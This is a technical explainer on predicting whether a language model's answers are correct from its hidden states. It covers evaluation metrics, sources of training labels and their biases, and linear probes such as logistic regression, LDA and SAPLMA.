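# Predicting Whether a Language Model's Answer Is Correct from Its Internal States

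## What a correctness estimator does and how it is scored

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. While producing text, a model computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states, and a small classifier trained on them can estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-14B which New York landmark is called "The Crossroads of the World". After writing out reasoning that mentioned and then rejected Grand Central Terminal, the model correctly answered Times Square and stated a confidence of 95%. A classifier that read the model's internal states just before the answer estimated the probability that this answer was correct at 0.727. Asked which UK city was European City of Culture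 in 1990, the model answered York, with a stated confidence of 85%, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The classifier gave York a probability of 0.665.

Xi and colleagues chose these two cases because the stated figure and the classifier's figure differed by about 20 points, so the size of the gap is not typical. A score of 0.665 for a wrong answer is not necessarily a mistake, since about a third of answers with that score should be wrong. We can't judge the classifier from the York example alone. We need many answers known to be right or wrong, and a method for comparing the classifier's scores with those outcomes.

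### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers, 40 in Qwen3-14B. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which has 5,120 entries in Qwen3-14B.

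Each layer adds something to the vector and passes it on. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is a token's hidden state after layer $\ell$. The feed-forward part works on one token's vector in isolation. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text, but only from one side: as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, it reads the states at the current position and at all earlier ones. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

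Because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, the state at the last token of a question can reflect the question but not the answer, which has not been generated yet. The state at the last token of the answer can reflect both.

### The task and the choices it leaves open

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally. A model answers a set of questions $q_i$ whose correct answers are known. Comparing each of its answers $\hat{y}_i$ with the known answer gives a correctness label $z_i$, which is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The estimator predicts the probability that $z_i = 1$. It may use the question, the model's answer and the model's internal states, but not a search engine or a second model. The labels apply only to that model's answers, since another model gets different questions wrong, and its hidden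 states are also different vectors.

The classifier in the Times Square case is about as simple as an estimator can be:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The classifier multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and applies the function $\sigma$ to map the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best fit the labels. A small classifier like this, trained while the language model stays unchanged, is called a probe, and a probe trained on correctness labels is called a correctness probe.

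The formula does not specify how to judge correctness or which internal state to use. Researchers mark answers by matching strings against a reference or by asking another language model to grade them. Some instead train on a proxy for correctness, such as semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of an answer varies over repeated samples. To choose the internal state, Xi and colleagues tried seven token positions and every layer, and settled on layer 24 at the last token before the answer.

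The classifier can also be much larger than a single set of weights. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) feed hidden states from several layers into BERT, a pretrained text encoder, to find the token at which a false passage begins. The language model's own weights can be trained too. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) retrained the entire model along with the estimator to predict which questions the model could answer. A good result with a frozen model shows that the information was already in the hidden states, but retraining may have added some of it from the labels.

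### Scoring the ranking

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose an estimator gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

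*HARISSA* (2026) reports the same 0.83 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for a probe that reads the hidden state after the answer, and 0.63 for one that reads it before the answer.

When a test contains several answers to each question, an estimator can get a high AUROC by telling easy questions from hard ones, because most pairs compare answers to different questions. Xi and colleagues therefore also computed AUROC only among answers to the same question. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and on three other question sets, this within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the AUROC over all pairs. For the Qwen probe it was 0.650, where guessing gives 0.5. Much of a high AUROC can therefore come from differences between questions, so it helps to know which pairs were compared.

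The other ranking measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve (also written AUPRC). Here the estimator flags answers it predicts are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags. PR-AUC averages precision as recall rises from 0 to 1.

PR-AUC can be computed for the same five answers by flagging the lowest scores first. The answer at 0.2 is wrong, so precision starts at 1. The answer at 0.4 is correct, so flagging it is a false alarm. The answer at 0.6 is wrong, which brings precision to 2/3. Averaging the precision at the two errors gives a PR-AUC of 0.83, which happens to equal the AUROC. Suppose correct answers were ten times as common, with the same scores, so that thirty were correct and two were wrong. The AUROC would not change, but flagging enough answers to catch the second error would also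 flag ten correct answers at 0.4. Precision at that point would drop to 2/12, and the PR-AUC to 0.58.

The level that pure guessing reaches moves too. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that random scores earn a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases, which is 0.4 in the small example and 0.06 in the large one. A PR-AUC therefore means nothing without the error rate beside it, and two published results show how far it can mislead in either direction:

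- Gupta and Buscaldi's detector looks for the first token of a false passage, and only 2.4% of tokens qualify. It has an AUROC of 0.895 and a PR-AUC of 0.362. That is fifteen times the guessing level, yet in use the detector caught 23% of the onsets, and nearly half its alarms were false.
- Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, tested detectors on a medical image model that got 76.5% of its answers wrong. One detector ranked answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.37, and still had a PR-AUC of 0.73.

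Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that correcting any misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises PR-AUC more when the pair is near the top. They argue that the choice of metric should therefore depend on how the ranking will be used, not on how rare a class is. Someone who has time to check only the twenty most suspicious answers has reason to prefer PR-AUC, but that reason doesn't apply to someone comparing two estimators with no particular use in mind.

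### Scoring the probabilities

Neither measure looks at the size of the scores. Halve all five in the example and the order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the average score falls from 0.56 to 0.28 although 60% of the answers are right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed rates, and its usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by score, commonly ten, and compute

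$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{z}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average score and $\bar{z}_b$ the fraction that are right. If 200 of 1,000 answers have an average score of 0.85 and only 60% of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.25 and adds 0.05 to the total.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned, and small samples inflate it. Xi and colleagues found an ECE of 0.015 for their probe on 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on random subsets of 500. An estimator can also have a perfect ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer a score of 0.73 on a test where 73% are right, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5.

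The Brier score guards against that. It is the average squared difference between score and label, so lower is better, and both bad ranking and bad calibration raise it. The five original scores have a Brier score of 0.17. The halved ones have 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 0.5 every time. Brier scores do not compare well across tasks, however. Xi and colleagues' probe gets 0.081 on TriviaQA, where a constant score of 0.73 would get 0.20. On SimpleQA, where the model is right only 6.6% of the time, the probe gets 0.076, which is worse than the roughly 0.062 that a constant score of 0.066 would get.

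SimpleQA was an out-of-distribution test for this probe, meaning a test on tasks or domains absent from its training data. An in-distribution test uses new questions from the same source as the training questions. The distinction matters most for calibration. Xi and colleagues ran their TriviaQA probe, unchanged, on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398. The probe had learned its scale on trivia, where the model was right 73% of the time, but the model was right on 94% of the mathematics problems. The model's stated confidence was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.045, but ranked the answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.638. Its ECE was low mainly because the model nearly always states high confidence and was nearly always right on this test.

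Poorly calibrated scores are easier to fix than a poor ranking. With some labelled answers from the new task, one can fit an increasing function that maps the old scores to better calibrated ones. This function keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

### What a trained estimator has to beat

Several methods need no training. The simplest uses the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer as it wrote them. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the reply "true". Agreement methods sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

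*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) tests methods of all these kinds on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The AUROC figures below cover trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and written biographies (FactScore-Bio).

| Method | Reads | Trained on labels | TriviaQA | GSM8K | FactScore-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
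| MARS | answer-token probabilities | no | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 |
| P(True) | the model's verdict on its answer | no | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 |
| Semantic entropy | agreement among samples | no | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| LARS | text and token probabilities | yes | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states | yes | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |

SAPLMA, the hidden-state classifier, beats every untrained method in the table by a clear margin on short answers but comes last on biographies. LARS, which is also trained on labels but doesn't use hidden states, does a little better than SAPLMA in all three comparisons. Some of the advantage that papers credit to looking inside the model may come from training on labels. The same may be true of the endoscopy benchmark, where the hidden-state method beat the best alternative by 9.5 to 33.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) but was the only one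 of the nine methods that Lawal and colleagues trained on that dataset.

The low compute a probe needs is as strong a reason to use one as its accuracy. The model has already computed the hidden state, so a linear probe adds a few thousand multiplications, whereas Lawal and colleagues' agreement methods needed ten extra answers per question. Agreement also fails when a model repeats its mistakes. One model in their benchmark answered "colon" in eight of ten samples when shown an image of the cecum, and a method that looks for contradictions between samples rated the answer as safe. Probes can also miss repeated mistakes. Xi and colleagues' probe still gave an average score of 0.67 when Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question however they shuffled the options.

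A probe also needs a model's hidden states, which many users cannot get because companies that sell access through a text-only interface do not provide them. Kang and colleagues therefore had to leave out the hidden-state methods when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A probe needs labelled answers as well. The probe that scored Times Square and York used about 10,000, all marked right or wrong by another language model.

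## Where the training labels come from

Most research groups cannot mark ten thousand answers by hand, so they use a formula or another language model to label them. Each method makes its own kind of mistake. Researchers usually train and score the estimator with the same labels, so these mistakes affect both steps.

### Ways of marking an answer

Question sets such as TriviaQA supply a short reference answer to each question. Marking a model's answer correct if it contains that string takes almost no computing, but this rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "elevation" where the reference has "relief". Some answers are hard to mark by any method. The reviewers for *HalluSAE* (2026) threw out 76 of 1,876 answers as ambiguous, often because a number lacked its unit or because the answer was more or less specific than the reference.

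Token F1 gives partial credit. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, uses the same formula but counts only words that occur in the same order in both texts. The researcher then picks a threshold and marks every answer that scores below it as wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier papers that set the ROUGE-L threshold at 0.3 or 0.5.

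Both scores penalize long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". The model replied with a correct twelve-word sentence that also named Jane Austen. Only one of the twelve words is in the reference, so the answer scores 0.15 and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$, so at a threshold of 0.3 it passes with five words and fails with six. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes, because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

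Using $R$ alone removes the length penalty. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) points out that an answer listing several candidates then passes if one of them is right.

An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It can recognise a paraphrase, but very little follows from a reference as short as "Paris". Valjakka and colleagues ran an entailment model with 11 billion parameters on 300 answers from Llama-3-8B and required each answer to follow from the reference. The model rejected 155 of the 166 correct answers and accepted one wrong answer.

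An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct. This requires one model call per answer. Santilli and colleagues compared common marking rules with human marks on 450 answers and found that LLM judges agreed most closely with the humans. They warn against using the same model both as the judge and as part of the estimator, because its mistakes would then affect both the labels and the estimates. For long texts, a judge can mark one claim at a time. GPT-4o labeled claims this way for some of the larger estimators attached to frozen models.

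Human marking is the standard for checking every other labelling method, but people also disagree. Two annotators working for Valjakka and colleagues independently marked the same 300 answers and agreed on 90.3% of them. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, they agreed on 85.9%. Marking by hand also takes a lot of work, so these sets are small. Janiak and colleagues collected human marks for 200 answers and Valjakka and colleagues for 900, which is enough to check an automatic rule but far fewer than the 10,000 used for Xi and colleagues' probe.

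Code can instead be checked with unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected output, so the program's length and style do not matter. Someone has to write the tests, and flaws in them produce wrong labels. A program with a bug passes if no test triggers the bug, and a correct program can fail if a test checks for something the task never specified.

All these methods mark one answer. A researcher can also sample many answers to a question, mark each, and use the share that are right as the label. That label describes the question rather than any particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained on labels of this kind. Generating and marking ten samples takes ten times as much work, and the estimate is still rough: if the model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. More samples reduce that error but not any bias in the marking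 rule. Using semantic entropy as the training target requires no marking, because it depends only on whether the samples agree.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose half the answers are truly right, and the marking rule flips each label at random with probability $e$. AUROC compares an answer labelled right with an answer labelled wrong. Let $A$ be the estimator's AUROC under perfect labels. Any such pair falls into one of four cases:

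| Labelled right / labelled wrong | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| truly right / truly wrong | $(1-e)^2$ | $A$ |
| truly wrong / truly right | $e^2$ | $1-A$ |
| truly right / truly right | $e(1-e)$ | $1/2$ |
| truly wrong / truly wrong | $e(1-e)$ | $1/2$ |

Multiplying across and adding up gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-2e) + e$$

With 10% of labels flipped, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.82. Every estimator's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking does not change.

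The loss is larger when one class is rare. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove a general result that covers this case. If a share $\pi$ of the answers labelled right are truly right, and a share $\pi'$ of those labelled wrong are truly right, then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (\pi-\pi')A + \frac{1-\pi+\pi'}{2}$$

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 10% of the labels are again flipped. Of the 180 answers labelled wrong, 90 are actually right, so $\pi'$ is 0.5, while $\pi$ is 0.99. The same estimator's measured score is now 0.70.

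Random label flips also affect training. The ranking that is best under clean labels is still best under flipped ones, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail for training losses that lack a certain symmetry. The logistic loss, the usual choice for probes, lacks this symmetry. Flips also shift the probabilities a probe learns. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right and 10% of labels flip, it has an 86% chance of being labeled "right", and a probe that fits the labels perfectly will output 0.86.

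Systematic labeling errors do more damage. For example, suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and 50 are wrong, and half of each group is long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a detector that scores short answers higher has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the marking rule rejects every long answer, only the 25 short right answers are labeled right, and the other 75 are labeled wrong. The detector ranks those 25 above the 50 long answers and ties them with the 25 short wrong ones. Counting a tie as half, its measured AUROC is 62.5/75, or 0.83.

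A perfect detector, which gives all right answers one score and all wrong answers a lower one, also gets an AUROC of 0.83, because it gives the 25 long right answers that the rule rejected the same score as the right answers it accepted. Nobody could tell this detector from a word counter using these labels. Random label errors could not raise a useless detector to 0.83, since they leave it at 0.5. More generally, Santilli and colleagues prove that whenever labelling errors correlate with a detector's scores, the measured AUROC is biased for that detector.

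### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

Janiak and colleagues measured the size of this effect on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions in NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The AUROC figures below are averages over the three question sets. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model's predictions, and Eigenscore measures how widely the hidden states spread over several sampled answers.

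| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

With ROUGE labels, counting the words in an answer works better than every published detector the paper tests, for both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy works best. Among the published detectors, switching from ROUGE to the judge's labels most reduces the score of perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

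The problem was worse for Mistral because it wrote long answers even when asked to be brief. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% under ROUGE and 39.0% under the judge, so ROUGE rejected at least four fifths of the answers the judge accepted. When the prompt included five sample questions with short answers, Llama copied the format and the two accuracy figures were 28.1% and 29.2%. Llama's average AUROC for perplexity was then almost the same under both labels. Getting the model to answer in the format of the references therefore removes much of the problem, at least for a model that follows the examples.

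Janiak and colleagues also compared both labels with human labels, and agreement was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. But they deliberately chose answers on which the judge and ROUGE differed, so the ROUGE figure exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong overall.

Under the judge's labels, length still scored about 0.64 for both models, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Santilli and colleagues tested four models on four question sets and found that length ranked last under judge labels, so how well length predicts correctness seems to depend on the model and the task.

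None of the detectors in the table learns from labels. Santilli and colleagues included trained probes, and their ranking also changed a great deal with the marking rule. ROUGE labels affect a trained probe twice, because it learns from them to treat long answers as wrong and then scores better for doing so when it is tested against ROUGE labels.

### Unsupported by the reference, or false

A judge also needs a definition of a wrong answer. Valjakka and colleagues separate two that papers often run together under the name "hallucination". Write $R$ for the reference and $R \models c$ for "the reference supports claim $c$". Each definition sets a label to 1 for a bad answer:

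- $y_{\text{faith}} = 1$ if the answer contains any claim $c$ with $R \not\models c$, that is, a claim the reference does not support.
- $y_{\text{fact}} = 1$ if the answer contains any claim that the reference contradicts, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". "Lyon" is bad under both definitions, and so is "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. The definitions give different results when a correct answer adds something true, such as "Paris, which lies on the Seine". That answer is bad under the first definition, because the reference does not mention the river, but acceptable under the second.

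Valjakka and colleagues tested how much this matters. They collected answers to 300 questions from each of three small open-weight models, and an annotator marked all 900 answers by the second definition. Seven judges then marked the same answers twice, once with a prompt to reject unsupported claims and once with a prompt to reject only contradicted or false ones. The results below are for the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, where the choice of prompt made the most difference for several judges. Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A false alarm is a good answer that the judge rejected, and a miss is a bad answer that it accepted.

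| Judge | Kappa, "unsupported" | Kappa, "false" | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 0.619 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 0.626 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 0.601 | 72 → 23 | 19 → 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 0.496 | 60 → 15 | 33 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 0.428 | 89 → 34 | 28 → 52 |
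| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 0.218 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

GPT-5.4 applied the first prompt literally and rejected 144 of the 147 good answers. Claude Opus 4.7 gave nearly the same verdicts under both prompts, so choosing a stronger judge does not determine which definition it will apply. Llama-3-8B became too lenient under the second prompt and failed to reject 117 of the 153 bad answers. The highest agreement any judge reached on any of the three sets was 0.779, compared with 0.808 between the two human annotators.

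A further test supports the explanation that true additions cause the false alarms. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the extra material out of answers, the false-alarm rate under the first prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also found that the ROUGE-L thresholds that best matched the human marks were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. Even at those thresholds, agreement with the human marks was weak to moderate, with a kappa of at most 0.483.

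The labels also depend on how refusals are counted. Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, since it asserts nothing false, whereas Janiak and colleagues count every refusal as one. With sample questions in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. If refusals are labelled as hallucinations, part of a probe's AUROC can come from recognising refusals, which anyone could do by reading the answer.

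### Answers the model did not write

Some datasets pair each question with a true answer and a false one written in advance, and researchers feed these to the model instead of having it generate answers. Nobody has to grade the answers, and the classes are balanced by design. But the hidden states come from a model reading someone else's answer. A probe trained on them learns to detect false statements in supplied text, which may not help it detect the model's own mistakes.

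HaluEval is a common source of such answers. Each item in its question-answering part contains a passage of background knowledge, a question, a right answer and a false one (*CHORD*, 2026). ChatGPT wrote the false answers (*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026).

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) ran 400 of these answers through three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on all three models. Methods that measure agreement among fresh samples stayed near 0.5, but the design guarantees this because the samples depend only on the question, and each question appears with both a true and a false answer.

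Answer length, rather than knowledge of the facts, may explain the near-perfect figure, because right answers in HaluEval are mostly short names and false ones are mostly long sentences. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found that word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on HaluEval's 10,000 question-answering items. They then kept equal numbers of true and false answers at every length, which lowered the AUROC for word count to 0.500 but left only 1,108 answers. Length is much less predictive in HaluEval's dialogue part, where *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.610 for length alone.

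The flaw in the dataset is therefore well established, but nobody has shown that Aiersilan's probes rely on it. Aiersilan reports no test on length-matched answers, which would be the direct way to find out. Two other results bear on the question without settling it:

- Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report that a probe of their own fell from 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers to 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. Another table in the same paper gives that probe only 0.64 when trained and tested on HaluEval, so the size of the fall is doubtful.
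- Volodichev and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on a larger collection that included the length-matched HaluEval answers, and got between 0.79 and 0.85. A classifier that saw only the words of the answer got 0.66. Some signal beyond length and wording survives, then, but the data and probes differ too much from Aiersilan's for a direct comparison.

HaluEval can also supply labels for a model's own answers. *CHORD* gives the model only the passage and the question, has it write an answer, and grades that answer using HaluEval's two prepared answers.

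A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, whatever their source. A probe trained on ROUGE labels estimates the chance that an answer overlaps enough with a short reference, while one trained on labels from a judge that rejects unsupported claims estimates the chance that an answer adds nothing to the reference. The choice of labels also affects how well a probe appears to transfer to a new task. Valjakka and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample by hand, using the definition the researcher cares about, before trusting any automatic label. Testing how well answer length alone predicts the same labels takes a few more minutes and would have exposed the problem with both ROUGE and HaluEval.

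## Linear probes on hidden states

Training a linear probe takes seconds once the data exist. Most of the work lies in collecting marked answers and in testing the probe on questions it has not met. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Put a few thousand questions to the model and keep its answers.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Run the model over each question and answer, and store the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer.
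4. Divide the questions into training, validation and test groups. All answers to a question go into the same group, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising questions from its training data.
5. Fit a classifier to the training group.
6. Choose the settings, such as the layer, by comparing scores on the validation group.
7. Score the finished probe on the test group.

Choosing a setting by its test score makes the result look better than it is. Aiersilan trained a probe at each of up to 33 layers, scored the probes on 80 test answers per dataset and reported the best layer, so the reported scores are probably a little high. When labelled answers are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

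### Three ways to find the weights

Logistic regression outputs $p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$ for answer $i$ and picks the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to an answer's actual label. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger. The penalty is useful because a hidden state often has more entries than there are training answers, in which case some set of weights will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Aiersilan, for example, had about 280 training answers per dataset and vectors of 3,584 or 4,096 entries. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, strengthening the penalty by lowering $C$ from 1 to 0.001 raised the average AUROC of probes on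 three instruction-tuned models from 0.935 to 0.957.

The difference-of-means method needs no optimisation. It averages the hidden states of the right answers ($\mu_1$) and of the wrong ones ($\mu_0$), and scores a new answer by how far its hidden state lies along the line between them:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{score} = \delta^\top h$$

This ignores how the entries vary among answers with the same label. Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, corrects for that variation:

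$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much each entry of the hidden state varies, and how each pair of entries varies together, among answers with the same label. $\Sigma$ has no inverse when there are fewer answers than entries, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction for covariance weakens and the direction of $w$ approaches that of $\delta$.

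LDA and logistic regression often produce nearly the same direction. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that the two directions coincide when the classes are equally common, follow normal distributions and share the same covariance.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and we have four right answers and four wrong ones.

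| Answer | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Difference of means: $2h_1$ | LDA: $5h_1 - 4h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Right | 4 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | 4 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Wrong | 2 | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| Wrong | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The right answers average (4, 3) and the wrong ones (2, 3), so $\delta$ is (2, 0) and the difference-of-means score uses only $h_1$. With ties counted as half, the score orders 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.81.

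For LDA, subtract each group's average from its members. Both groups then contain (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every right answer now scores at least 4 and every wrong one at most 2, so the AUROC is 1. The second entry takes the same four values in both groups, so it can't separate them on its own. But it rises and falls with the part of $h_1$ unrelated to correctness, so subtracting it removes noise.

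Without a penalty, the weights of a logistic regression would turn towards (3, −2), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups. They would also keep growing, because larger weights push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

### SAPLMA

By 2015, researchers were training classifiers on word vectors, mostly to look for grammar and word meaning (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used the same idea to detect false statements. Their method, SAPLMA, is the hidden-state classifier that Kang and colleagues later tested on trivia and biographies.

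Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, they filled in sentences from tables and made the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each sentence to a language model and passed a hidden state to their classifier, SAPLMA, which was a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units rather than a linear probe. To check that the network had not just learned facts about one subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

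Random guessing would be 50% accurate. At the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Accuracy for Llama ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same network reached only 54% when given vectors from BERT, a separate text encoder, so the wording alone gave little information about correctness.

On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b generated, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, partly because the classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true when only 49% were. After Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to set a better cut-off, accuracy at the best layer was 71%.

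*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that, in earlier work, SAPLMA also failed on statements containing "not". A probe trained only on plain statements may learn to detect associations, such as the one between Paris and France. A plain statement that links the two is usually true, but a negated one is usually false. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better when the training data included both forms.

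### How much of the signal lies along one direction

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* tests how complicated a probe needs to be. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets: TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied documents. Each dataset pairs true answers with false ones written in advance, and the probes read the hidden state at the last token. The AUROC figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

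| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression after removing $\delta$ | 0.499 |
| $\delta$ alone | 0.834 |
| LDA with a regularised covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |

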